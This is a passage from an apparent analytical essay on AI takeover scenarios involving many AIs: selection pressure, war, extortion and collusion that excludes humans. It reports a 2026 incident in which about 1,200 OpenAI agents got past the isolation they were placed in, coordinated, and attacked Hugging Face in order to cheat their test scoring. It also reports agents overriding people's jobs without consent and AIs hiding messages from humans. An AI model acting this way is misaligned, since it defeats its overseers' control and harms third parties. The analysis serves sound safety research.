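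Some claims that AI models are alike have turned out to be too strong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that different developers' models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) pointed out that the earlier paper had compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. It found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers to the same request still counted as similar by the original standard even when they expressed plainly different ideas. The original answers met that standard two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether the models are more alike than human writers would be.

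Another, more basic weakness of the evidence is that companies train their models to be helpful and inoffensive to similar customers, so the models may give similar answers without having similar goals. The pessimist cares about what an AI would want once it no longer had to please anyone. Those goals might differ more than the answers do, particularly if each training process went wrong in its own way, or they might be just as similar, if the same data and methods lead to the same faults. Studies of today's assistants can't settle this, but they do suggest that a pessimist should count AIs from a handful of similar companies as fewer independent draws than there are companies.

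More variety would probably require AIs built for different purposes, with different data and training methods. Simply having different companies make them would help less. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared the values that models claim to hold and found that a model's family, size and release order were not enough to predict them. Models from different families often had values as similar as those of models in the same family.

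Similarity among the AIs does less to weaken the argument from moral public goods. That argument depends on the AIs having different main goals, so that none gets its way through the others, but also on their sharing some lesser concern. Human writing is full of concern for human welfare, and every developer's models learn from it. If each AI kept even a little of that concern alongside its main goals, a large enough number of them could find it worthwhile to spend resources on human welfare together, although none would do so alone.

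## What competition does to the AIs' values

The comparison of one AI with many has so far assumed that each AI's values are fixed from the start, but competition could change them. AIs that copy themselves and compete for the same chips and energy meet the conditions for natural selection, which could shrink the share of power held by AIs with good values or alter the values themselves. If selection did this reliably, a world that began with a tenth of its AIs aligned could end with none. Premise 3 would then fail even if all the calculations about shares and trade were right.

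### How selection could remove values

An AI can copy itself as fast as it can get hardware. A copied mind needs no childhood, as Bostrom (2004) pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, so a population of digital minds could double in days or less. Unchecked copying increases the population exponentially, but resources would grow only in proportion to a power of the time elapsed, even if colonists left Earth in every direction at the speed of light. The population therefore grows until the average AI has just enough to keep running. From then on, an AI that uses resources for art, rest or looking after humans has less left for making copies than a rival that doesn't, and its kind becomes rarer.

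The blogger Scott Alexander told this story about rats in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The rats reach an empty island and multiply until food runs short. Those that still spend time on art then lose out to those that have given it up. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts from the essay, groups such Malthusian traps with other cases in which each individual's best move leaves the group worse off.

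The more aligned AIs spend on human welfare, and the longer they do so, the further they fall behind AIs that spend nothing on it. Suppose that aligned AIs begin with 10 percent of all resources and spend a twentieth of their income on human welfare, while the others reinvest everything. Each time the others double their holdings, the aligned AIs complete only 0.95 of a doubling. Growing from the energy humanity uses today to the entire output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings. By then the others have grown about 4.6 times as much as the aligned AIs, whose share has dropped from 10 percent to a little over 2 percent.

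Two percent of the Sun's output is still hundreds of billions of times humanity's present energy use, which is ample for keeping people alive. But the drop is a severe loss for anyone with linear values. What happens after the AIs have claimed all the sunlight matters even more. If they then respect each other's property, the share stays near 2 percent. If the faster growers can keep taking resources from the rest, the share halves over every period in which they could have doubled 20 times, and it approaches zero.

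Bostrom draws the same distinction between losing everything and keeping a shrinking fraction, and regards both as disasters, because the growers would use up space and matter that could have served better purposes. In one outcome he describes, minds outsource more and more of their functions to specialist modules, starting with arithmetic and language and ending with decisions about their own lives, because minds that do everything themselves are less efficient. This could produce a rich and intricate society in which nobody feels anything. In another possible outcome, the minds stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work. Bostrom was writing about uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains, but the argument doesn't depend on where the minds came from.

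Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AIs in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs only variation, some inheritance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development arguably has all three already, since companies release many models, build new ones on old ones, and keep the kinds that customers and armies choose. Hendrycks expects this to favor AIs that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power.

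Some experimental evidence supports the part about deception. In a 2025 paper, which Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* connects to Alexander's essay, El and Zou trained language models to compete for the approval of audiences. The models that became better at winning customers, votes and attention also became more deceptive. People chose what to reward, so the experiment resembles a market more than a struggle for survival, but selection among AIs would begin in a market.

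### How strong the pressure would be

Competition has changed human life against most people's wishes before. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered foragers and gradually pushed them out, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. Assadi uses this example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to explain what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

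Modern life seems much less constrained. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Technology now changes so quickly that no set of practices stays advantageous long enough to drive out the others, and selection could catch up once change slows. AIs might not have even this temporary freedom, because a population that turns over in days can adapt between technological changes.

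Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the despairing view treats competition as practically perfect, so that anyone who won't sacrifice everything for an advantage loses to someone who will. Real competition is imperfect. This matters a lot over the 44 doublings, because an aligned AI that spent half a percent of its income on people, instead of 5 percent, would still hold almost 9 percent of the resources at the end.

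A patient AI could do better still. If it cares about the distant future, it doesn't need to spend anything on its values now. It can compete as hard as the most ruthless rival and turn to what it cares about only when it is safe. Selection would then remove impatience but not altruism. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument. The good actors who want to fill the universe with flourishing lives could wait, but people who need food and clean air this year couldn't. The plan also depends on a safe period arriving. If one never does, the patient altruist keeps reinvesting forever, and its behavior looks the same as that of a rival with no values at all.

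The number of AIs matters here too. If five AIs share power and each copies itself exactly, selection can shift resources toward whichever grows fastest, but it acts on only five sets of goals. It has far more variation to act on in a population of millions that people and AIs are constantly modifying. Selection is therefore a stronger argument against releasing open weights than against adding another leading laboratory.

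### Bostrom's remedy and what it costs

Bostrom considers two ways to stop the process. The first is to prevent ruthless variants from appearing. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but minds also change as they learn, upgrade themselves and combine with others. The original population would also already contain some individuals who want to multiply at any cost. The second is to change the incentives, for example by taxing minds that shed everything except their productive functions and subsidizing those that still live well.

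A tax of this kind works only if nobody can escape it. A country that taxed its most productive minds would grow more slowly than a neighbor that didn't, and selection would start again among countries. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy before falling behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could sustain such a policy. He uses the term broadly, so a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers would count.

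Assadi allows that the competition could be stopped by a world government, by strong agreements among several powers, or by a technology that made defense so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of the three happens, its probability is at least the chance that none does. Someone who gives each a 30 percent chance, supposing that the others don't happen, should put that probability at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or at least about 34 percent. Ruling out a single ruler in advance, as the pessimist hopes to, removes the first of the three and raises the figure to 49 percent.

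But Bostrom's remedy assumes a singleton that wants to protect what is worth having. An unaligned AI could halt selection just as effectively, and it would use that power to preserve its own goals. No rival could outperform it and nobody outside could object, so even arbitrary goals would persist. Bostrom warns that a singleton brings a risk of permanent global oppression. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state would have no foreign country to compare itself with, and could stagnate without falling behind.

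The pessimist has to compare one AI whose values last forever with many AIs whose aligned share may shrink. With a 10 percent chance of alignment and linear values, a singleton is worth 0.10 in expectation. A population of AIs that starts with a 10 percent aligned share, which then shrinks over 44 doublings, is worth about 0.02, unless trade or patience offsets the loss. Many AIs can still be better for human survival, which requires only a small aligned share, but only if that share stops shrinking and the remaining aligned AIs are strong enough to defend people.

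### Millidge's reply: competition also made us

In his December 2025 talk, Millidge used plankton to question whether harsh competition destroys all values. Plankton live in nearly uniform water, all need sunlight, and have been competing under Malthusian conditions for a very long time. Yet the ocean holds an enormous variety of them, when it would hold only one kind if competition always ended with one perfect competitor.

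Millidge gives several reasons. Improving any single ability brings diminishing returns, and an organism with a fixed energy budget can't be best at everything, so different species specialize. Each new species also creates openings for others, such as predators and parasites. And when one type becomes common, every other type gains by learning to exploit it, which reduces the common type's advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to a coalition forming against whoever is winning.

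Diversity alone doesn't answer Bostrom, who assumed that life would remain complex and asked whether anyone would be there to enjoy it. Millidge's more important argument is that human values such as friendship, curiosity, anger and fairness are themselves products of competition. A group that cooperates beats individuals who don't, so cooperation spreads. Cooperation then needs protection against cheats, and anger makes people punish them even when doing so harms the punisher. Envy helps prevent any one member from becoming so strong that the others no longer matter. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as honor, justice and charity, and passed them on. On this view, spare resources do little to foster values, because a population that has plenty to spare mostly changes at random.

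Bostrom had considered a related hope that play, music and humor might survive as resource-intensive displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. He doubted it because digital minds wouldn't need to attract mates, an auditor could certify their abilities with fewer resources than any display, and some of these displays are worthless in themselves. Millidge's version is stronger because the values he describes are useful and aren't mainly displays of fitness.

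### Would AIs meet his conditions?

Millidge lists six conditions for competition to produce cooperative values: roughly equal power, dealings that can benefit both sides, policing of cheating and deception, memory and reputation, good communication, and limited computing power. He raises doubts about several of them.

AIs may not stay roughly equal in power, because they can copy themselves. A human who becomes rich is still one person with one lifetime, but an AI that gets twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of itself, all working for the same ends. Millidge answers that an AI stronger than any single rival can still be weaker than all its rivals together, so they can form coalitions against it. That might keep AIs roughly equal to each other, but it would not help humans, who would be far weaker than any of them. One reader commented under the talk that humans developed kindness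 toward others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

Deals that benefit both sides become rare when each side wants only one thing, as with Annie and Bob and their different gods. Millidge worries that an AI devoted entirely to paperclips and another devoted entirely to staplers would be in the same position.

The need to catch cheats produced much of human morality, including anger and the ideas of honesty and loyalty. AIs might be able to read each other's code or internal states, which would make deception very hard. Millidge thinks such a world could be extremely cooperative but would have little use for the values humans developed against cheating. He allows that this may be a good thing. Assadi doubts that AIs will read each other so easily. If future AIs resemble today's neural networks, their own code may be about as opaque to them as human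 brains are to us. Even ordinary code can hide things. In a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest, the winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

Reputation can work better among AIs than among people in one way, since AIs needn't forget a betrayal and may expect to deal with each other indefinitely. But an AI that can start a fresh copy or retrain itself overnight could leave its record behind, unless the others insist on knowing where every copy came from.

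Communication is the condition AIs would meet most easily, but two AIs that can exchange internal states directly may find it simpler to merge than to trade. Millidge accepts that such mergers could end in a singleton. He thinks the singleton would have to offer its members some mixture of their values to persuade them to join, so its values would be less arbitrary than those of an AI that had conquered everyone.

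Limited computing power may be the hardest condition to maintain. In Millidge's account, a rule such as "do not steal" saves an agent from having to work out, case by case, whether stealing would benefit it. An AI that could do that calculation every time would not need the rule. It might still cooperate constantly, but only because each calculation favored cooperation.

Several of the abilities that would make AIs better than humans at cooperating would therefore also remove the need for humanlike values. A world of AIs could be peaceful and productive, as Millidge hopes, but still lack the things he hoped competition would preserve.

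### The objections under the talk

The strongest objection in the comments is that caring about a friend differs from finding friendship useful. People drop a useful habit as soon as it stops being useful. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched after a brief conversation. If AIs cooperate for similar reasons, they will turn on their allies once that serves their goals better, even without superintelligence. Human friendship is more stable because evolution fixed the drive, and individuals can't easily change it when it becomes inconvenient. The commenter adds that a sufficiently strategic AI wouldn't need curiosity, play or anger either, since it could decide to explore, experiment or punish whenever that served its goals.

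Millidge could answer that language models learn human values from human writing, and he does argue that they understand those values very well. But a model can understand a value without holding it. The outcome probably depends on how AIs acquire their drives. If training gives an AI some concern for others that it can't or won't remove, that concern could work as evolved friendship does. An AI that can rewrite itself may keep only what helps it win, although many AIs would presumably want to protect their current goals, which would slow the change.

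Other commenters accepted that AIs would cooperate but asked with whom. Corporations have reputations, keep contracts and form alliances, which helps people coordinate, but one reader remarked that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Machines might likewise trust one another and form coalitions that exclude humans, and those machines might experience nothing, which would be close to the society with nobody in it that Bostrom describes. Another reader expected that humans would be dead in such worlds and that the interesting cooperation would begin only after the bad players had lost.

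One commenter also thought evolution could have found quite different drives that worked as well as ours, so competition among AIs might settle on values that differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Someone else argued that no natural force reliably produces goodness, including competition and its absence. In a reply that appears to be Millidge's, the writer mostly agreed, maintaining only that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and conceding that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

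That concession leaves the pessimist's argument weaker than the talk first suggests, but it still has some force. Millidge advises making as many AIs as possible aligned, even imperfectly and in different ways, so that those with overlapping values can band together against the worst. Premise 3 requires only that good values present at the start survive competition, and a coalition that restrained the most ruthless growers could achieve this.

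### What happens when agents share a task

Nobody can run an experiment on how competition affects AIs' values in the long run. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested a more immediate question, whether a group of AI agents does as well as a single agent's behavior would suggest.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several people with competing requests access to one shared resource. In some runs one agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In others each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each setting and usually 20 runs per scenario. The table shows the results for two of Anthropic's models in three of the settings.

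| Setting and score | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients seeking urgent slots in a full clinic (% booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked) | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

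In the remaining setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the researchers recorded whether the final booking honored one person's particular request. The coordinator's bookings did so about twice as often as the teams' bookings.

Many of the failures were mundane. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases but had seen it in only 47 to 67 percent. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 percent for trying again. In the clinic, adding three instructions raised Opus 5's team from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84.

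GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so choosing agents purely by group results would tend to reward overriding other people's wishes.

The people in those tasks wanted different things. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed that source of conflict in *Aligning AI Teams*. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and working toward the same goals. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating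 a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95 percent of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so every team had to sacrifice one goal or the other.

Single agents leaned toward safety, but teams of the same model often didn't. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Across the two tasks, the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with capability.

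Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it once they knew. In their statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. On the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

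Neither experiment tested whether competition erodes values. No agent copied itself, lost resources to a rival or disappeared for being too generous, and the agents' underlying dispositions didn't change. Stronger AIs would probably learn to avoid many of the failures, such as unread messages and unclaimed work. The coordinator in *Worse Together* was benevolent and tried to serve everyone, so its advantage shows what is lost by giving up a good singleton, which the pessimist doesn't expect to be available.

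The agents' similarity may have made some results worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, told 50 copies of a GPT model that others might follow the same traffic tip. The warning made them crowd onto one road, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one agent there could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Small differences between agents can break this pattern. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups running on the model Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average when each agent received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Agents running on another model, Haiku, made the same choice whether or not their numbers differed.

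The general point that carries over best to stronger AIs is that a group can behave worse than any of its members would alone. Many AIs that each had a little concern for people might therefore fail to protect them, because each could leave the job to the rest. Putting one agent in charge of safety worked in the experiments because the others were on the same team and let it change their work. Rival AIs would first have to agree on who held that authority, and then trust it not to use the position against them.

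## Wars, deals and mergers between AIs

AIs that share power will want different things, and they could settle their disputes by fighting, making deals, or merging into a single AI. Their choice affects how many centers of power remain and what happens to people.

### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that both sides want. Two rational parties should therefore prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) what stops them from finding one.

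In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the first side wins a war with probability p, and fighting loses the first side a and the second side b, measured as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. An AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants only staplers could therefore divide the galaxies peacefully, even though neither has any use for what the other builds.

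Fearon gives two main reasons why wars happen anyway. Each side hides information about its strength, and neither can trust the other's promises.

If both players feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. With costs of $20 each, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent. With costs of $5 each, the limit is 110 percent. An AI with backup copies in many places might lose less in a war than a country does, so slight overconfidence on both sides could rule out a deal.

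The two sides could in principle correct their estimates by sharing information. But each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so claims of strength are hard to believe. Proving an advantage can also remove it, as when an AI demonstrates a flaw in its rival's defenses and so prompts the rival to repair it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher who co-drafted the comparison of one superintelligence with many, explains why an AI's strength is especially hard to judge. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, there have been no AI wars to learn from, and AIs can behave unpredictably in new situations. Goldstein is writing about wars between AIs and people, but these points apply equally to wars between AIs. He also expects AIs and people to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which should be less of a problem between AIs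 that learned from similar data.

### Promises that a shift in power breaks

Even parties that agree on how strong each of them is may fight if they can't rely on each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Millidge hopes that memory and reputation will keep AIs honest, but they would therefore deter broken contracts better than surprise attacks that destroy the victim. They could still deter such an attack if other AIs survived and were strong enough to punish the attacker.

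The danger depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose, in the $100 example, that whoever attacks first wins 75 percent of the time. Each side can then expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them that much. If the attacker wins only 65 percent of the time, each side expects $45, so some splits are better for both than attacking. Fearon doubts that this problem has caused many wars by itself. In 1914, Europe's leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had already been living at peace with the same weapons. Past peace might reassure AIs less if their weapons changed every few months.

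Shifts in power are probably the greater danger. Suppose two AIs share an income of $100 a year for ten years. A war costs each of them $100 and gives the winner all the income. They are evenly matched today, but from next year one of them would win a war 80 percent of the time. If the declining AI fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 100, or $400. If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year. After that, its rival need only offer what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 900 − 100, or $80. Peace is worth at most $180 to the declining AI, so it attacks. Both would do better by splitting the income evenly over the ten years, which would give each of them $500. The rising AI would promise that split today to avoid a war, but next year it would gain by breaking the promise.

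Fearon's general version has no final year. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, and c the cost of war to the declining side. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much both sides value the next period compared with the present one. The declining side attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Patience makes war more likely in this model. If δ is 0.99 and a war costs as much as ten periods of income, the right-hand side is only 0.001, so a rise in the rival's chances from 50 to 51 percent is enough to cause an attack. Patience could help altruistic AIs survive competition, but it could also make them quicker to start a preventive war. The model exaggerates the temptation to attack because it assumes a single war settles everything permanently.

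Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual change, which may leave time to renegotiate. AIs could jump ahead by gaining unexpected abilities or by improving themselves. Disputes over sources of power, such as chips, are also hard to settle, because each chip an AI gives up weakens its position in the next round of bargaining.

A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of what makes it stronger. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensating other states after one of them gained territory. Such a concession might be easier for AIs, because an AI can share a better training method and still keep it. The stronger AI would lose its advantage, though, so it would probably share only if it took the risk of attack seriously.

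Some prizes, such as the right to make the world's laws, seem impossible to divide. The parties could draw lots for them, but the loser might then go to war anyway. Powell (2006) therefore treats disputes over indivisible prizes as another case where nobody can enforce the parties' promises.

Such a war could start before any AI holds power. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes of war to countries and finds a significant risk that they will fight when one is close to building superintelligence.

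Wars between AIs could kill people even if neither side wanted to harm them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft about superintelligences, that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs are aligned. Each decisive war would also eliminate a center of power, so a series of them could end with one AI ruling alone.

Wars can stay limited if both sides recognize the same stopping point, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side benefits from restraint only if it expects the other to show restraint too. AIs that learned from human writing would know the rule against attacking civilians, and might adopt it for that reason. But many people live near the power plants and data centers that an AI would most want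 to destroy, so obeying the rule could put it at a military disadvantage.

### Threats and extortion

Bargaining can also make the world worse, even without a war. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Bob loses the resources if he agrees, and the animals may suffer if he refuses, so either way he would prefer a world without Alice.

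Bob might assume Alice is bluffing, because once he has refused, mistreating the animals takes effort and gains her nothing. She needs a way to commit in advance to carrying out her threat. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might do this by changing its own goals. Its threats would be believable if it truly wanted to carry them out and others could see at least part of its goals. Its target could use the same method to become an AI that never gives in to threats. If each changes itself before learning what the other has done, the threat is carried out and both lose.

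A threat to cause human or animal suffering makes sense only against someone who cares about that suffering. An AI that rules alone has no rival to threaten, whatever its goals are. If all the AIs are indifferent to suffering, threats between them will concern other things, such as paperclips. The danger is greatest when some AIs care about suffering and others don't. If each of N AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that some are aligned and others aren't is 1 − 0.9^N − 0.1^N. That is 18 percent with two AIs, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. With five or more AIs, this is almost exactly the chance that at least one is aligned, which was the basis for expecting people to survive.

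How much carried-out threats matter depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose that AIs use 1 percent of the future's resources to carry out threats and 99 percent to create good lives. If a unit of resources does as much harm when used for threats as it does good when used for good lives, the total is 98 instead of 100. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the total is 99 − 100, or −1, and the whole future is slightly worse than nothing. Forethought says this could happen if the correct moral view gives more weight to bad things than to good ones, or if severe suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than comparable happiness. On views that limit how good the future can be but not how bad, even a few carried-out threats could outweigh everything else.

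Someone who ranks futures by their worst suffering might therefore prefer a single AI that fills the galaxies with paperclips. That future would contain nothing good, but it might also contain little suffering. However, a single AI could still cause enormous suffering for its own purposes, for example by running miserable conscious workers. If there were several AIs, an aligned one with some power might persuade it to treat them better. Still, the possibility of threats seriously weakens premise 3 for people with this view. For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, threats would reduce the advantage of having several AIs but probably wouldn't remove it.

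Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Good agents are probably less willing to make them, so they could lose much of their share of power by giving in to others. An aligned AI with a tenth of the world's power might use half of it on its blackmailers' projects.

Strong AIs might agree to ban threats, but AIs that profit from threats would have reason to resist a ban. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept such a ban or that it would last, and says it hasn't studied the subject closely. Few people have written about threats between AIs publicly, partly because spreading the ideas could encourage them. Nobody has a good estimate of how common such threats would be.

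Aligning AIs with their users wouldn't necessarily prevent conflict between them, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the Center points out that an AI might do its best for its user and still negotiate badly, or misunderstand which risks the user would accept in a dispute. It also suggests that alignment may not be necessary for reducing conflict. Work on helping AIs avoid threats and wars could therefore be useful even if people fail to align them, and a pessimist could support it without adding to the number of AIs.

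### The deal that leaves people out

AIs that avoid war could still make a deal that harms people. They would find it easier to negotiate with each other than with people, and together they would have the power to take whatever they wanted. An alliance of AIs might therefore keep the peace among its members but exclude humans.

An analogy with colonization supports this. Suppose two industrial nations, old enemies, both want a small tribe's land, and the tribe's chief secretly offers to help each against the other. The nations' diplomats talk constantly and understand each other's hints, while the chief meets them only now and then. Both nations soon learn about the offers and use them as bargaining chips in larger talks about trade. Each can offer the other more than the chief can, so they divide the land between them. They still hate each other, but they had many more chances than the chief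 to look after their interests.

AIs could have an even larger advantage over people in coordinating with each other. AIs that reason in similar ways might predict each other's choices without communicating. They might prove their intentions by letting others inspect their code, or hide messages from people in ordinary text. Faster and more frequent communication would be enough for the argument, even without these abilities.

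Close contact between insiders doesn't always hurt outsiders. Prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and meet each other far more often than they meet any one client, yet most of them serve their clients reasonably well. But the law binds lawyers too, and they couldn't survive without other people, whereas AIs with their own robots and power plants might not need humans.

The AIs might also have reasons to get rid of people, who could build competing AIs and who use land and energy. But stopping people from building AIs should be much easier than killing those people, and leaving them alive would take very few resources. A coalition with even one member that cared about people would probably have enough resources to spare them.

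### Allies, informers and the fear of being next

Colonial history was less one-sided than the analogy. Thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside the Spanish against the Aztec Empire, and Tlaxcala kept special privileges under Spanish rule for generations. In North America, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, kept much of its independence for decades by dealing with both Britain and France. But the analogy fits other episodes well, such as the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European rivals agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African representatives present.

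Smaller peoples had leverage when rival empires needed their soldiers, trade or knowledge of the land. They lost much of it when the rivalry ended. After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, the British felt less need to court Native nations and cut back on the gifts that had sustained their alliances. The cutback helped provoke Pontiac's War in 1763, and the British then resumed the gifts. People might have similar leverage over early AIs that still need humans to run power plants and chip factories, but it would shrink as robots took over the work.

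People could also promise a reward, backed by contracts and courts, to an AI that informed on the others. An AI plotting with others to seize power would have only the promises of its fellow conspirators, who are already lying to people. If enough AIs feared an informer, the plot might never start.

This defense would work only if people made the offer, which they might not do, and could recognize a true accusation. Recognizing one could become impossible if the accused AIs were much smarter than the judges and told convincing stories of their own. The reward would tempt an AI with modest wants, but an AI that wanted half the galaxies would probably expect to gain more from the plot.

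The conspirators also have to consider what happens after they rob people. Suppose five AIs hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units of resources, and people hold 2. If the AIs divide people's property in proportion to their power, the weakest AI adds 0.2 units to its 10. If joining the robbery raises its own chance of being robbed of everything next by more than about 2 percentage points, it loses on average. Weaker AIs might therefore defend a rule that protects everyone's property, including people's.

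The AIs could avoid this risk with the rule "never take from another AI", which is as clear as "never take from anyone". People kill animals for food without worrying much that this makes murder more likely. The AIs' fear of being next protects people only if the AIs see people as members of the same group, or if the line between AIs and people is blurred. Merging people with machines, or giving AIs legal rights alongside people, might blur it.

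Trust between AIs can both help and harm people. AIs that can make binding promises should have fewer wars and make fewer threats, but they can also agree to exclude people without fearing betrayal. If they can't make such promises, people may be useful as allies, but wars and surprise attacks become more likely. Playing AIs against each other works best as a survival strategy when the AIs trust each other enough to avoid war but not enough to conspire against people.

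### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI offers some evidence about how readily AIs coordinate. In July 2026, the company ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive was to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

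The agents organized themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message on their main board, 53 of them had posted. They assigned each other work, named owners for shared projects and let others veto risky plans. Some ruined their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn from an experiment. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically. METR didn't notice any of them free-riding on the others' work.

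More than 90 percent of the agents that were active on the board when the attack began took part soon afterward. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but METR describes only one that refused entirely.

The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. Some accidentally undid each other's work. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody answered. METR relied heavily on AI models to analyze the records and warns that they made mistakes, so some details may be wrong.

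The incident is evidence against any plan to protect people by keeping AIs from communicating, but it is much weaker evidence about how rival AIs would behave. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the others ran on another OpenAI model. They also had almost the same goal, and a trick that one agent discovered could help all of them. If copies with a shared goal count as one center of power, the 1,200 agents were closer to one AI than to many. Training may also have contributed to their cooperation, since an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations.

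The agents rarely traded favors explicitly, and most helped freely, as one might expect of copies with a common goal. AIs from competing companies, each able to gain at the others' expense, would have more reason to hold back information, demand payment or betray an ally. An experiment with such AIs would better test whether rivals would join forces against people.

### Merging into one AI

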